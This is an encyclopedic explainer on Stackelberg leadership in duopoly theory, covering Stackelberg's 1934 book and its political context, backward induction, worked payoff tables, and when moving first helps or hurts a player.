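# Stackelberg leadership: what a player or a coalition gains by moving first

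## Stackelberg's 1934 duopoly and how it is read today

Stackelberg leadership is a model in economics and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One player, the leader, commits to an action first, foreseeing how the others will respond. The others, the followers, observe that action and then choose what suits them best. The model is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg (1905–1946), a German economist who analysed markets with two sellers (duopolies) in his 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*. It is now the standard account of how a player, whether a single firm or a coalition whose members choose together, can gain by acting first.

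In his 1934 book, Stackelberg classified sellers by the attitude each takes to the other, whereas the textbook model now named after him classifies them by who moves first. Understanding what follows from this difference requires a few ideas from game theory, most of them newer than the book.

### A market with two sellers

Sellers A and B offer the same product, and each must decide how much of it to produce. Buyers pay a price equal to 12 minus the total output, so every extra unit from either seller lowers the price for both. Production costs nothing. To keep the game small, let each seller produce 3, 4 or 6 units. A player's payoff is what the player gets out of the game, in this case profit: the price times the seller's own output. If A produces 6 and B produces 3, the price is 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. The nine possible results are these, with A's profit first:

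| | B produces 3 | B produces 4 | B produces 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A produces 3** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 | 9, 18 |
| **A produces 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 | 8, 12 |
| **A produces 6** | 18, 9 | 12, 8 | 0, 0 |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the most, given what the others do. A's best reply is to produce 4 if B produces 3 or 4, and to produce 3 if B produces 6. B's best replies to A are the same. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the others'. In this game's only Nash equilibrium, both sellers produce 4 and each earn 16. They would each earn 18 if both produced 3, but then either could get 20 by raising output to 4.

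The Nash equilibrium is the usual prediction for simultaneous play, in which each player chooses without seeing the others' choices. Two firms that set their outputs a month apart still play simultaneously if the second knows nothing about the first one's decision.

If A chooses first and B sees the choice, backward induction solves the game from its last move to its first. B moves last and, as before, its best reply is 4 if A produces 3, 4 if A produces 4, and 3 if A produces 6. A would therefore earn 15, 16 or 18 respectively, so it produces 6. B responds by producing only 3 and earns 9.

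A's output of 6 is not a best reply to B's output of 3, because A could earn more, 20, by cutting back to 4. If A were free to do so after B had settled on its output, A's opening choice would not influence B. Worse for A, if B's choice were final and A's were not, B would in effect be the leader. Moving first therefore helps only with commitment, meaning a choice that cannot be revised after the other side has responded.

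### What Cournot and Bowley left him

The idea of two sellers choosing outputs comes from the French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 imagined two proprietors selling water from mineral springs. Each chooses the output that earns him the most, assuming the other's output stays fixed. In Cournot's solution, neither can earn more by changing only his own output, so economists now describe it as the Nash equilibrium of a game in which the sellers choose outputs simultaneously. In the table, this is the result with 4 units each.

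The assumption is easier to see in symbols. Wiese, in *Microeconomics*, a set of university lecture slides, writes the first seller's profit as

Π₁ = p(x₁ + x₂)·x₁ − C₁(x₁),

where x₁ and x₂ are the two outputs, p is the price that buyers pay at that total output, and C₁ is the first seller's cost. When this seller thinks about raising x₁, the profit depends partly on what happens to x₂. Cournot's seller supposes that nothing happens to it.

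In *The Mathematical Groundwork of Economics* (1924), the British statistician and economist Arthur Bowley allowed each seller's output to depend on the other's. He observed that the problem then has no definite answer without knowing what each seller thinks the other is likely to do. This treatment is more general than Cournot's, but it gives no forecast, because the result depends on what each seller guesses about the other.

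Stackelberg openly counted himself an heir of Cournot, Bowley and the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, as Hollard notes in *La théorie de Stackelberg* (2000). The first pages of *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), the English translation of Stackelberg's book, explain why he took up the problem. Economists had one well-defined equilibrium for markets with so many competitors that no individual's behaviour affects the price, and another for monopoly, but he wrote that they still disagreed about the cases in between. Cournot had a determinate answer, Joseph Bertrand had attacked it in 1883 on the ground that sellers compete by undercutting each other's prices, and others doubted that any determinate answer existed.

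### Dependent and independent sellers

Stackelberg reduced Bowley's endless range of guesses to two. A seller in the *dependent* position takes the rival's output as given and chooses the best reply to it. A seller in the *independent* position expects the rival to be dependent, and chooses the output that will be most profitable once the rival has adjusted. In the profit formula, the dependent seller holds x₂ constant. The independent seller replaces x₂ with the rival's best reply to x₁, so a change in x₁ changes both terms of the total.

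The gain from moving first depends on how strongly the rival adjusts. Wako and Ohta's *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations* uses a price of a − (x₁ + x₂) and a constant unit cost, written here as c. The rival's best reply to x₁ is then (a − c − x₁)/2, so it cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit the first seller produces. A dependent seller takes the rival's output as fixed and so expects the price to fall twice as far as it does. The independent seller takes the rival's cut into account and therefore produces more.

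Each of the two sellers can take either of two positions, which gives three cases. In the first, both sellers are dependent, so each takes the other's output as given. The only outputs at which neither wants to change are Cournot's. In the table, each seller then produces 4 units and earns a profit of 16.

If A is independent and B dependent, A produces 6, B replies with 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. This asymmetric case is the one that now bears Stackelberg's name. (With B as the independent seller it is the same case with the names exchanged.)

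If both are independent, each produces 6 and expects the other to produce 3, which would give a price of 3 and a profit of 18. But total output is 12, so the price drops to zero and neither earns anything. Stackelberg called this the Bowley duopoly, although Bowley had not singled it out as the outcome. The same happens with other numbers. In the formulas of Wako and Ohta, each independent seller produces (a − c)/2, so together they produce a − c and the price falls to the unit cost.

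Each seller's expectation about the rival turns out to be right in the first two cases but wrong in the third, the Bowley duopoly, where both sellers learn of their error as soon as the goods reach the market.

### Why he thought the leader could not rest

Every position in Stackelberg's duopoly gives at least one seller a reason to move, and he did not treat even the asymmetric case as a solution. According to Wako and Ohta, he held that neither seller would accept the follower's role permanently, because the follower earns less than the leader. They quote his expectation that "the duopolist who initially gave in will make a new attempt" at dominance, which would bring back the Bowley duopoly. Cournot's case is also unstable, because a seller whose rival is content to be dependent gains by becoming independent, earning 18 instead of 16 in the table.

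We can test the argument by treating the two positions as actions in a game, with the profits just found as payoffs. Against a dependent rival, independence earns 18 and dependence earns 16. Against an independent rival, independence earns nothing and dependence earns 9. A follower whose rival is determined to lead therefore does best to keep following, and envy of the leader's higher profit does not by itself change that. One firm leading and the other following is a Nash equilibrium of this game, whichever firm leads.

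Stackelberg's claim of instability follows only if the firms compete over time and the follower can hope that the leader will give in. A follower that rebels loses 9 in each period of the fight. If the leader then backs down, the former follower earns 18 per period instead of 9, so one period of leadership makes up for one period of fighting. Rebelling is worthwhile if the leader is likely to yield soon, but pointless if the leader cannot yield. Wako and Ohta point out that a firm that wants to force another to follow has to invest aggressively and irrevocably, for example by piling up stock or building a production facility. The instability claim therefore looks reasonable for two sellers who can change their outputs from month to month, but weak where one of them has sunk its money into a plant.

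Heertje (1996) reached a different conclusion in *On Stackelberg's oligopoly theory*. He traced how Stackelberg developed the analysis, including its mathematical appendix, and then examined it in light of game theory. He concluded that in a dynamic game the Cournot equilibrium will emerge, rather than an endless struggle or a lasting leader. This is a serious alternative to Stackelberg's forecast, but it does not settle the question, because a game repeated among the same players can have many equilibria. Which one emerges depends on what the sellers can observe and how much they care about later profits.

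The Bowley duopoly can also last if somebody subsidizes it. Wako and Ohta describe a producer with a monopoly who sells through two competing retailers. Suppose the highest price any buyer would pay is 8 above the producer's unit cost. If one retailer leads and the other follows, the producer earns 12, the leader 2 and the follower 1. If both retailers act as leaders, they compete their margins away and sell more, so the producer earns 16 and they earn nothing. Rebates that raise each retailer's profit to the leader's 2 would cost the producer 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, leaving it with 11 and 12. The producer therefore prefers that both retailers act as leaders, even after paying the rebates.

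Wako and Ohta see this at work in Japanese frozen food and beer, where retailers keep cutting prices. The food manufacturer Ajinomoto paid its retailers rebates of 3.5 to 5 per cent of gross sales a year, and the brewer Asahi paid 7 to 9 per cent. These rebates fit the account but do not establish that the retailers behave as rival leaders, since producers have other reasons to pay rebates. The example still helps show where Stackelberg's problem lies, because the retailers no longer hold a false belief. Each knows that the other will not follow, and counts on the producer to cover the loss.

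### From unstable markets to the corporative state

Stackelberg considered the missing equilibrium the main finding of the book and did not want to repair it with a better model. In *Landmark History of Economic Thought* (2011), the fifth chapter in the English edition, he wrote that duopoly lies at the heart of what he called "unstable market structures". The German word, *gleichgewichtslos*, literally means "without equilibrium". This is stronger than "unstable", because an unstable market can still have an equilibrium that it drifts away from once disturbed. He put bilateral monopoly, where a single seller faces a single buyer, in the same group.

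The sixth and last chapter turns to policy. Von Stackelberg began it by cautioning that the theoretical picture "does not directly describe reality", since it only shows relationships that may also exist in an actual economy (*Market Structure and Economic Policy*, 2011). The chapter's headings then cover, in order, the significance of unstable markets in the real economy, the safeguarding of equilibrium as a task of economic policy, and a theoretical model of "Fascist corporative markets". The last phrase refers to Mussolini's Italy, where the state grouped employers and workers by branch of industry into corporations that it supervised. Stackelberg had studied in Italy in 1932.

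The political economy is thus part of the book's argument. Konow (1994), in *The Political Economy of Heinrich von Stackelberg*, calls it a unique defence of fascist economic policy that rests on neoclassical analysis, the ordinary economics of self-interested buyers and sellers. Baumert (2021), in *Heinrich von Stackelberg y el nacionalsocialismo*, uses archives to document that Stackelberg joined the Nazi party on 1 December 1931 and the SS on 30 June 1933, and later turned against the regime. Senn (1996), in *A short sketch of Stackelberg's career*, warns against inferring Stackelberg's economics from his politics, and complains that many writers in English have misjudged his work in this way. The warning is fair for the duopoly analysis, whose validity depends on its own arithmetic, but less so for the last chapter, where Stackelberg himself connected his economics to his politics.

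The argument has weaknesses even apart from its politics. It assumes that the fight for leadership continues, but in the game of positions a follower has good reason to give in. It also assumes that the fight does harm. In the Bowley duopoly, however, the sellers ruin each other while buyers get the goods at cost, so the case for intervention has to rest on later effects, such as bankruptcies or waste. And a state that imposes order on two sellers may well do so at the price they prefer. Present-day users of the model rarely face these problems because they replace the fight for leadership with a binding commitment by the leader. This gives them an equilibrium, so there is no unstable market for a corporation to stabilize.

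### Attitudes then, moves now

The modern reading distinguishes Cournot from Stackelberg by timing. Wiese's slides, for example, describe Cournot competition as simultaneous and Stackelberg competition as sequential. The publisher's summary of von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* applies this reading to the 1934 book itself, crediting it with a market in which "the leader firm moves first".

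Stackelberg's wording suggests that he was describing the sellers' attitudes rather than the order in which they move. He wrote of dependent and independent positions, and he repeatedly used the verb *sich richten* for the dependent seller's conduct. The translators, Damien Bazin, Lynn Urch and Rowland Hill, render it literally as "to orientate oneself". A seller can orientate himself towards a rival without waiting for the rival to act. Time does enter the book when the seller who gave in tries again for dominance, but it separates successive attempts and does not order the two sellers' choices within a single round of the game.

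The list of cases is better evidence than the vocabulary. In the Bowley duopoly, both sellers hold the independent position, each with a mistaken belief about the other. A theory of moves cannot include this case, because two sellers cannot both move first. Modern models with more than one leader describe a different case. Julien's *On Noncooperative Oligopoly Equilibrium in the Multiple Leader-Follower Game* (2016), for instance, studies markets with several leaders and several followers. In models of this type, the leaders choose at the same time and know that the others lead too. With two such leaders and no followers, the game is Cournot's, and each leader produces 4 units in the table, whereas Stackelberg's two independent sellers would produce 6 each and earn nothing.

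Early reviews helped lead English-speaking economists to read the book as a story of leaders and followers. It had no English translation for 77 years, so those who did not read German depended on reviewers, among whom Baumert lists John Hicks, Nicholas Kaldor, Oskar Lange, Frederik Zeuthen and Wassily Leontief. Leontief's review, *Stackelberg on Monopolistic Competition* (1936), translated *sich richten* as "to follow", which is a natural choice but implies that there is a leader. Keppler, in his review of the new English translation (2016), traces a number of misunderstandings of the book to its first reviews. This one verb probably did not produce the modern reading by itself, however. Game theorists later needed a simple example of sequential play, and the asymmetric duopoly provided one.

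By 1940 Stackelberg's book had a secure place in the theory of markets between competition and monopoly. Triffin placed him alongside Edward Chamberlin, Joan Robinson and Pareto in his survey of the field that year, *Monopolistic Competition and General Equilibrium Theory*.

Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, later wrote in an endorsement of von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium* that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium by many years. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced that concept in 1965 to deal with empty threats. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point at which every player knows what has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach.

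In the two-seller example, suppose A again moves first, and B announces that it will produce 4 if A produces 3, and 6 if A produces more. If A believes this, its three options are worth 15, 8 and 0, so A produces 3 and B earns 20. The two plans are best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game, and the second mover comes out ahead. But if A produced 6 anyway, B would earn nothing by carrying out its threat and 9 by producing 3. Because the threat is not a best reply in that subgame, Selten's test rules out this equilibrium and leaves the one from backward induction, in which A produces 6 and B produces 3.

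Maskin is right about the calculation. Stackelberg's independent seller works out the rival's best reply to each output it might choose, then picks the output that is best given those replies. In a game of two moves, this is backward induction. But Stackelberg did not draw Selten's conclusion that the result is an equilibrium, where sensible players stay. He saw it as a temporary advantage that the rival would contest.

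The independent seller also needs to know the rival's best replies. The modern model normally assumes that the leader knows them from the start, a stronger assumption than the original's. Claude and Tidball (2025), in *Revisiting Stackelberg in his own light*, return to what they take to be Stackelberg's own description, in which the leader starts with a guess about how the follower will react. The leader acts on the guess, sees the follower's actual reply, corrects the guess and acts again. Claude and Tidball find conditions under which this process converges, others under which the leader's ignorance raises the two players' joint payoff, and others under which the usual intuitions about the advantage of moving first need qualification.

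## Solving the game and measuring the leader's gain

With only three output levels to choose from, A earned 18 by moving first and 16 when the sellers moved simultaneously. To see where the extra 2 comes from and what changes its size, we now let the sellers produce any amount, including fractions, and keep the rest of the example the same.

### From the last move to the first

*Extensive Form Games* (Levin, 2002) presents backward induction as a procedure for solving any game with one leader and one follower. For the two sellers, the calculation takes five steps, with x₁ as A's output and x₂ as B's.

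1. Write down the payoffs. A's profit is (12 − x₁ − x₂)·x₁ and B's is (12 − x₁ − x₂)·x₂.
2. Find the follower's best reply. By the time B chooses, x₁ is a fixed number. Extra output earns B the price, 12 − x₁ − x₂, but it also lowers the price of the x₂ units B already sells. The two effects balance when 12 − x₁ − x₂ = x₂, so B's best reply is x₂ = 6 − x₁/2.
3. Substitute that reply into the leader's payoff. The price becomes 6 − x₁/2 and A's profit becomes (6 − x₁/2)·x₁, which depends on A's output alone.
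4. Maximise. A's profit is zero at outputs of 0 and 12 and forms a symmetrical arch in between, so it peaks at 6. B replies with 3, the price is 3, and the profits are 18 and 9.
5. Compare with simultaneous play. There A's output must also be a best reply, x₁ = 6 − x₂/2, and only outputs of 4 and 4 satisfy both equations. The price is 4 and each seller earns 16, so the leader's gain is 2.

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, describes the solution as the point on the follower's best-reply line where the leader's profit is highest. These are some of the points A can choose from:

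| A's output | B's best reply | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

The simultaneous outcome is on this list, because B's best reply to 4 is 4. Montagnana checks this for a general straight-line demand in *Oligopoly Notes*. Since A can choose 4, leading cannot leave it worse off in this market.

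A can also miss its best output without losing much. It earns more than in simultaneous play at any output between 4 and 8, and being a whole unit off the best output lowers its profit by only 0.5. B's profit is much more sensitive to A's choice, falling by about 3 for each unit A adds near A's best output.

### Why the extra output pays

Suppose both sellers produce 4 and A considers a fifth unit. If B kept producing 4, the price would fall to 3 and A's profit would fall from 16 to 15, which is why neither seller expands under simultaneous play. But if A moves first, B sees the fifth unit and cuts its own output to 3.5. Total output rises by only half a unit, the price falls to 3.5, and A earns 17.5.

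Wiese, in *Advanced Microeconomics*, separates the two forces with calculus. If p is the price and X is total output, the extra revenue that A gets from a small increase in its own output is

p + x₁·(dp/dX) + x₁·(dp/dX)·(dx₂/dx₁).

If B's output did not change, A would gain the sum of the first two terms, which is the price of the extra output less the fall in price on everything A already sells. The last term, which Wiese calls the follower effect, is the part of that loss that A recovers because B cuts back. When both produce 4, the three terms are 4, −4 and +2. The first two cancel, as they must at a Nash equilibrium when production is free, so A's profit grows at a rate of 2 per unit. The rate drops to 1 when A produces 5 and to zero when it produces 6, so it averages 1 over the two extra units and A gains 2 in total.

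If B's output did not respond to A's, the last term would be zero and A would stay at 4. In price competition, a follower typically responds to a higher price by raising its own, which changes the advantage of moving first.

### The same game with letters

Now let the price be a − bQ, where Q is total output, and let each unit cost c to produce, with a greater than c. Osborne solves this market for b = 1 and Montagnana solves it for c = 0. The same steps with both letters kept in give:

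| | Each seller, simultaneous play | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | (a − c)/3b | (a − c)/2b | (a − c)/4b |
| **Profit** | (a − c)²/9b | (a − c)²/8b | (a − c)²/16b |

The price is (a + 2c)/3 under simultaneous play and (a + 3c)/4 with a leader. The leader's profit is (a − c)²/72b higher than under simultaneous play, an increase of one eighth. The follower's profit is seven sixteenths lower. A bigger market or a steeper demand line changes the amounts of money but not these fractions.

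A textbook section, *Oligopoly with Identical Goods but with a First-Mover*, shows the same proportions in an imaginary oil market. When Saudi Arabia and Iran choose output simultaneously, each pumps 20 million barrels a day and the price is $80 a barrel. If Saudi Arabia chooses first, its daily profit rises by $150 million, from $1,200 million to $1,350 million, while Iran's falls by $525 million, from $1,200 million to $675 million.

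The leader's output, (a − c)/2b, is also the monopoly output given by the formula in Bonanno's lecture note *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Whatever A produces, B's best reply halves the margin that A would have earned on that output as the only seller. This halves A's profit at every output, so the same output still maximizes it. The leader therefore earns half the monopoly profit, 18 instead of 36 in the example. The match in output depends on straight-line demand and equal, constant unit costs, so leaders in other settings need not produce the monopoly output.

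### Buyers gain more than the sellers lose

The two sellers together earn less with a leader, 27 instead of 32. Gibbons, in *Dynamic Games of Complete Information*, shows that the follower must be the one who pays, and he needs no formulas to do it. The leader could have had its simultaneous profit and chose something else, so it must be earning more. The price is lower, so the two firms together earn less. The follower must therefore be worse off. (The middle step relies on total output already being above the monopoly level, since below that level a lower price would raise joint profit.)

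Consumer surplus, the buyers' gain, is the most they would have paid for what they bought minus what they did pay. When the price falls by 1 for each additional unit sold, it equals half the square of total output.

| | Total output | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One monopolist** | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| **Simultaneous play** | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
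| **Leader and follower** | 9 | 3 | 27 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| **Both produce the leader's 6** | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Going from simultaneous play to leadership gives buyers 8.5 and costs the sellers 5. Most of the buyers' gain is a transfer of 8 from the sellers, because the price of the first 8 units drops by 1 each. The ninth unit adds 3.5 of new value, since buyers value it at 3.5 on average and it costs nothing to make. Buyers pay the sellers 3 for it and keep 0.5.

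On these figures, a regulator who values a dollar equally no matter who holds it should welcome a leader. The Bowley duopoly in the bottom row has an even higher total, but sellers with any overheads could not sustain it.

Gibbons uses the follower's loss to show that extra information can hurt a player in a game, although it can never hurt a person deciding alone, who can ignore it. If B could not see A's output and A knew this, B would earn 16. Because B can see it and A knows that, B earns 7 less.

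### A threat the follower would not carry out

B might try to avoid this loss by announcing that it will produce 4 whatever A does. If A believes the announcement, its best output is also 4, and both earn 16. Since 4 is also B's best reply to 4, these strategies form another Nash equilibrium of the sequential game, with the same outcome as simultaneous play.

Backward induction rules out B's announcement that it will produce 4 for the same reason it rules out B's earlier threat to produce 6. If A produces 6 anyway, B earns 8 by sticking to 4 and 9 by cutting back to 3, so A has no reason to believe the announcement. *Game Theory Reading Notes* (Chu, 2023) reproduces a game tree with these payoffs from Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1991 textbook.

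The follower's plan therefore has to be a rule that covers every output A might choose, rather than a single number. Wiese illustrates this with two pairs of strategies that both lead A to produce 6 and B to produce 3. In the first, B produces 3 whatever A does. This is not even a Nash equilibrium, since A would rather produce 4.5 against a fixed 3. In the second, B replies to any output x₁ with 6 − x₁/2, and this pair survives backward induction.

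If the follower's threats did not have to be credible, the game would predict almost nothing. Levin shows that a suitable threat could then support any output by the leader, from zero up to the amount that would by itself drive the price to zero. For example, B can hold A to an output of 2 by planning to produce 5 if A produces 2, and enough to drive the price to zero if A produces anything else. A then earns 10 by producing 2 and nothing otherwise, while B earns 25.

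Flooding the market could cost B a great deal, whereas sticking to 4 when A produces 6 costs B only 1 and reduces A's payoff by 6. Backward induction treats both threats as equally empty because it assumes that B takes the higher payoff, however small the difference.

Actual leaders may be less sure that the follower will maximize its own payoff. Levin cites an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) in which the first player could take a safe 80 or leave the choice to the second player. The second player then chose between 90 for the first player and 70 for themselves, or 20 for the first player and 68 for themselves. A self-interested second player would take the 70, so the first player should leave them the choice and collect 90. More than half of the first players took the safe 80. One reason may be that the second player would lose only 2 by making the wrong choice.

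A similar doubt would make A more cautious. If A thinks there is a one-in-three chance that B will produce 4 whatever A does, then producing 6 earns A 16 on average, the same as it earns by producing 4. Its best choice is 5, which earns 16.67 on average. So B's announcement can change A's choice even if it is probably a bluff. This departs from the standard model, in which A is certain that B will choose its best reply.

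### How costs change the gain

Suppose A's unit cost is c₁ and B's is c₂. A's output is (a − 2c₁ + c₂)/3b in Montagnana's solution for simultaneous play and (a − 2c₁ + c₂)/2b in Wiese's solution with A as leader. Leading thus raises A's output by half and cuts its profit per unit by a quarter, whatever the two costs are. Since 3/2 × 3/4 = 9/8, A's profit is still one eighth higher when it leads, as long as both firms produce.

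One eighth of a large profit is more than one eighth of a small one, however, so the gain in money depends heavily on who leads. With the price again equal to 12 minus total output:

| A's unit cost | B's unit cost | A's profit, simultaneous play | A's profit as leader | Leader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| 0 | 3 | 25 | 28.1 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 5 | 32.1 | 35 | 2.9 |
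| 0 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

In the first row, A leads but earns far less than its follower's 20.25, because moving first does not make up for A's high costs.

The gain stops growing soon after B's unit cost reaches 4. At that cost, A produces 8 as leader and B's best reply is to produce nothing. If B's cost is somewhat higher, A can keep B out by producing just enough to bring the price down to B's cost. Once B's cost reaches 6, B stays out even under simultaneous play, so A gains nothing by leading. The gain is therefore largest when B's cost is high but B would still produce under simultaneous play.

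When costs are unequal, the effect of leadership on welfare also depends on which seller leads. When the high-cost seller leads, as in the first row, total output rises from 7 to 7.5 and buyers benefit, but the high-cost seller makes one unit more and the low-cost seller half a unit less. The combined surplus of buyers and sellers falls from 53.5 to about 52.9. When the low-cost seller leads against a rival with a unit cost of 3, the combined surplus rises from 53.5 to 62.7.

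The fraction of one eighth also depends on each firm's unit cost staying constant at every level of output. Osborne sets an exercise in which producing x units costs x², so each extra unit costs more than the last. If the price is still 12 minus total output, each seller produces 2.4 and earns 11.52 under simultaneous play. A leader produces about 2.57 and earns 11.57, a gain of less than half a per cent. The gain is small because the follower now cuts back by only a quarter of a unit for each unit the leader adds, and the leader's extra output is expensive. Applying the textbook figure of one eighth to an industry working near capacity will therefore overstate the value of leading many times over.

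Fixed costs can have the opposite effect. In another of Osborne's exercises, production costs nothing per unit, but a firm that produces anything must pay 4. Under simultaneous play each firm still produces 4 and now earns 12. If A leads with 6, B replies with 3 and earns 5 after the fixed cost, while A earns 14. But if A produces 8, B's best positive output is 2, which brings in just enough to cover the fixed cost, so B does equally well by staying out. In equilibrium it stays out, because if it entered, A would want to produce slightly more than 8 to keep it out, and there is no smallest amount above 8. A sells 8 units at a price of 4 and earns 28 after the fixed cost, so it gains 16 from leading, compared with 2 if it produced 6.

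Osborne (2017) points out in *ECO316* that the follower, B, affects this market without producing anything, because A would make only 6 units if B did not exist. By the same arithmetic, a fixed cost of about 0.8 is enough to make keeping B out more profitable than sharing the market. B's absence does not hurt buyers in Osborne's example, since they pay 4 a unit, the same price as under simultaneous play.

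## When moving first helps, does nothing or hurts

The leader in the quantity duopoly earns more than it would under simultaneous play, and also more than its follower. In many games these two comparisons have different results. A seller that announces its price first usually earns more than under simultaneous play, but the rival that waits earns even more. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shows their hand first loses, because the opponent can choose the hand that beats it.

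### What the leader can fall back on

If the simultaneous game has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no player randomizes, the leader can commit to its own action from that equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium action is a best reply, and if it is the only best reply, the leader gets its equilibrium payoff. The leader will commit to a different action only if that gives it a higher payoff. If there are several pure equilibria, the leader can pick the one it prefers.

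The argument requires that a pure equilibrium exist and that any tie among the follower's best replies be harmless to the leader. The game below has a harmful tie. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Top** | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Leader plays Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Top and Left form the only pure equilibrium, which gives the leader 2. But once the leader has committed to Top, the follower earns 1 from either Left or Right and may well choose Right, which gives the leader 0. A leader who expects this commits to Bottom and gets only 1.

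These ties do not arise when the follower has exactly one best reply to each move the leader can make, as in the quantity duopoly. In such games moving first cannot hurt the leader, but how much it helps, and whether it helps the leader more than the follower, depends on how the follower responds.

### Substitutes and complements

Two players' actions are strategic substitutes if one player doing more makes the other want to do less, and strategic complements if it makes the other want to do more. *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, describes the distinction in terms of aggressive play, which means a higher output or a lower price. When one firm becomes more aggressive, its rival gains less from a small increase in its own aggression if the actions are substitutes, and more if they are complements.

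The outputs in the quantity duopoly are substitutes, because the follower cuts its output by half a unit for every unit the leader adds. Prices are complements in the following example. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, so a seller that charges more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is the rival's, and production costs nothing.

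A seller's profit, p·(12 − 2p + r), is highest at p = 3 + r/4, so it raises its price by 0.25 when the rival raises its own by 1. If both sellers set their prices simultaneously, each charges 4, sells 8 units and earns 32. A leader that charges p knows that the follower will charge 3 + p/4. The leader will therefore sell 15 − 1.75p units and earn 15p − 1.75p², which is highest at a price of about 4.29.

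| Leader's price | Follower's best reply | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 3.88 | 31.06 | 30.03 |
| 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.14 | 33.15 |
| 4.50 | 4.13 | 32.06 | 34.03 |
| 5.00 | 4.25 | 31.25 | 36.13 |

Moving first raises the leader's profit by 0.14, which is less than half a per cent, compared with one eighth in the quantity duopoly. The follower gains about eight times as much as the leader, because the leader charges a higher price and the follower undercuts it. Buyers pay more to both sellers. In the quantity duopoly, leadership instead lowered the price, and buyers gained while the follower lost.

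The leader gains for the same reason in both markets. A small move away from the Nash equilibrium has almost no direct effect on its profit, so it can choose the direction that brings about the response it wants. In the quantity market, it produces more to make its rival produce less. In the price market, it charges more to make its rival charge more. The leader earns more than it would under simultaneous moves in either case, but its extra output hurts the follower, whereas its higher price helps it. Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that, more generally, when the two players are identical, the leader earns more than the follower if the follower's best-reply line slopes down, and less if it slopes up.

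Bulow and colleagues show that both quantities and prices can be either substitutes or complements. Prices are complements when demand follows a straight line, but quantities can also be complements when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1 per cent price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage.

In one market of this type, the leader gains nothing. Suppose that buyers spend 48 in total whatever the price, and that each unit costs 3 to produce. If the leader produces x, the follower's best reply is 4√x − x. This is 3 if the leader produces 1, 4 if it produces 4, and 3 again if it produces 9, so the outputs are complements up to 4 and substitutes beyond. Under simultaneous play, each seller produces 4, where the follower's response changes direction, and earns 12. A leader would earn 9 by producing either 1 or 9, and 12 by producing 4. It can't earn more than 12, because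 the follower hardly reacts to changes in the leader's output near 4.

### Why the follower does not land in between

The ranking in the price example is typical of markets with straight-line demand. Van Damme and Hurkens (2004), in *Endogenous price leadership*, study two sellers who each sell 1 − p + a·r units, where p is the seller's own price, r is the rival's price and a lies between 0 and 1. They find that each seller does best as a follower, next best as a leader and worst under simultaneous play. Their argument for identical sellers needs almost no algebra. The leader charges more than the simultaneous price, and the follower charges somewhat less than the leader. If the follower matched the leader's price, both would earn the same. The follower chooses to undercut, so it must earn more than it would by matching. Undercutting reduces the leader's sales, so the leader must earn less.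 The leader still earns more than under simultaneous play, since it could have chosen the simultaneous price.

Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, found that the follower in a symmetric game earns either more than the leader or less than it would under simultaneous play, whether the firms set prices or quantities. He assumes that the game has a unique symmetric Nash equilibrium, and that a player's payoff from its best reply changes in only one direction as the opponent's action increases.

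Let b(x) be a player's payoff from a best reply to the rival's action x, and suppose that b rises with x, as it does when x is the rival's price. Let N be the action that both players choose when they move simultaneously, and suppose the leader commits to a different action, L.

If L is higher than N, the follower's reply, R, is lower than L, because the best-reply curve meets the line of equal actions only at N and lies below that line above N. The leader earns at most b(R), the most anyone can earn against R. The follower earns b(L), which is larger than b(R), and so does better than the leader, as in the price market.

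If L is lower than N, the follower earns b(L), which is less than b(N), its payoff under simultaneous play. The quantity duopoly is an example if we treat a smaller output as a higher action, so that the rival still prefers higher actions. The leader's 6 units are then a lower action than the 4 units it produces under simultaneous play, and the follower earns 9 instead of 16.

This argument holds even if the best replies don't slope the same way throughout. In a 2003 version of the work, von Stengel noted that the players therefore either both want to move first or both want to move second, which makes it hard to explain how they settle on an order.

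A player can gain a lot by letting the other move first. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 from an airline that has lost their identical luggage. If the claims differ, the airline pays both travellers the lower amount, plus 2 for the one who claimed it and minus 2 for the other. Each traveller wants to undercut the other by 1, so both end up claiming 2 when they claim simultaneously. But if one traveller first makes a visible and irrevocable claim of 100, the other's best reply is 99. The first traveller then gets 97 and the second gets 101.

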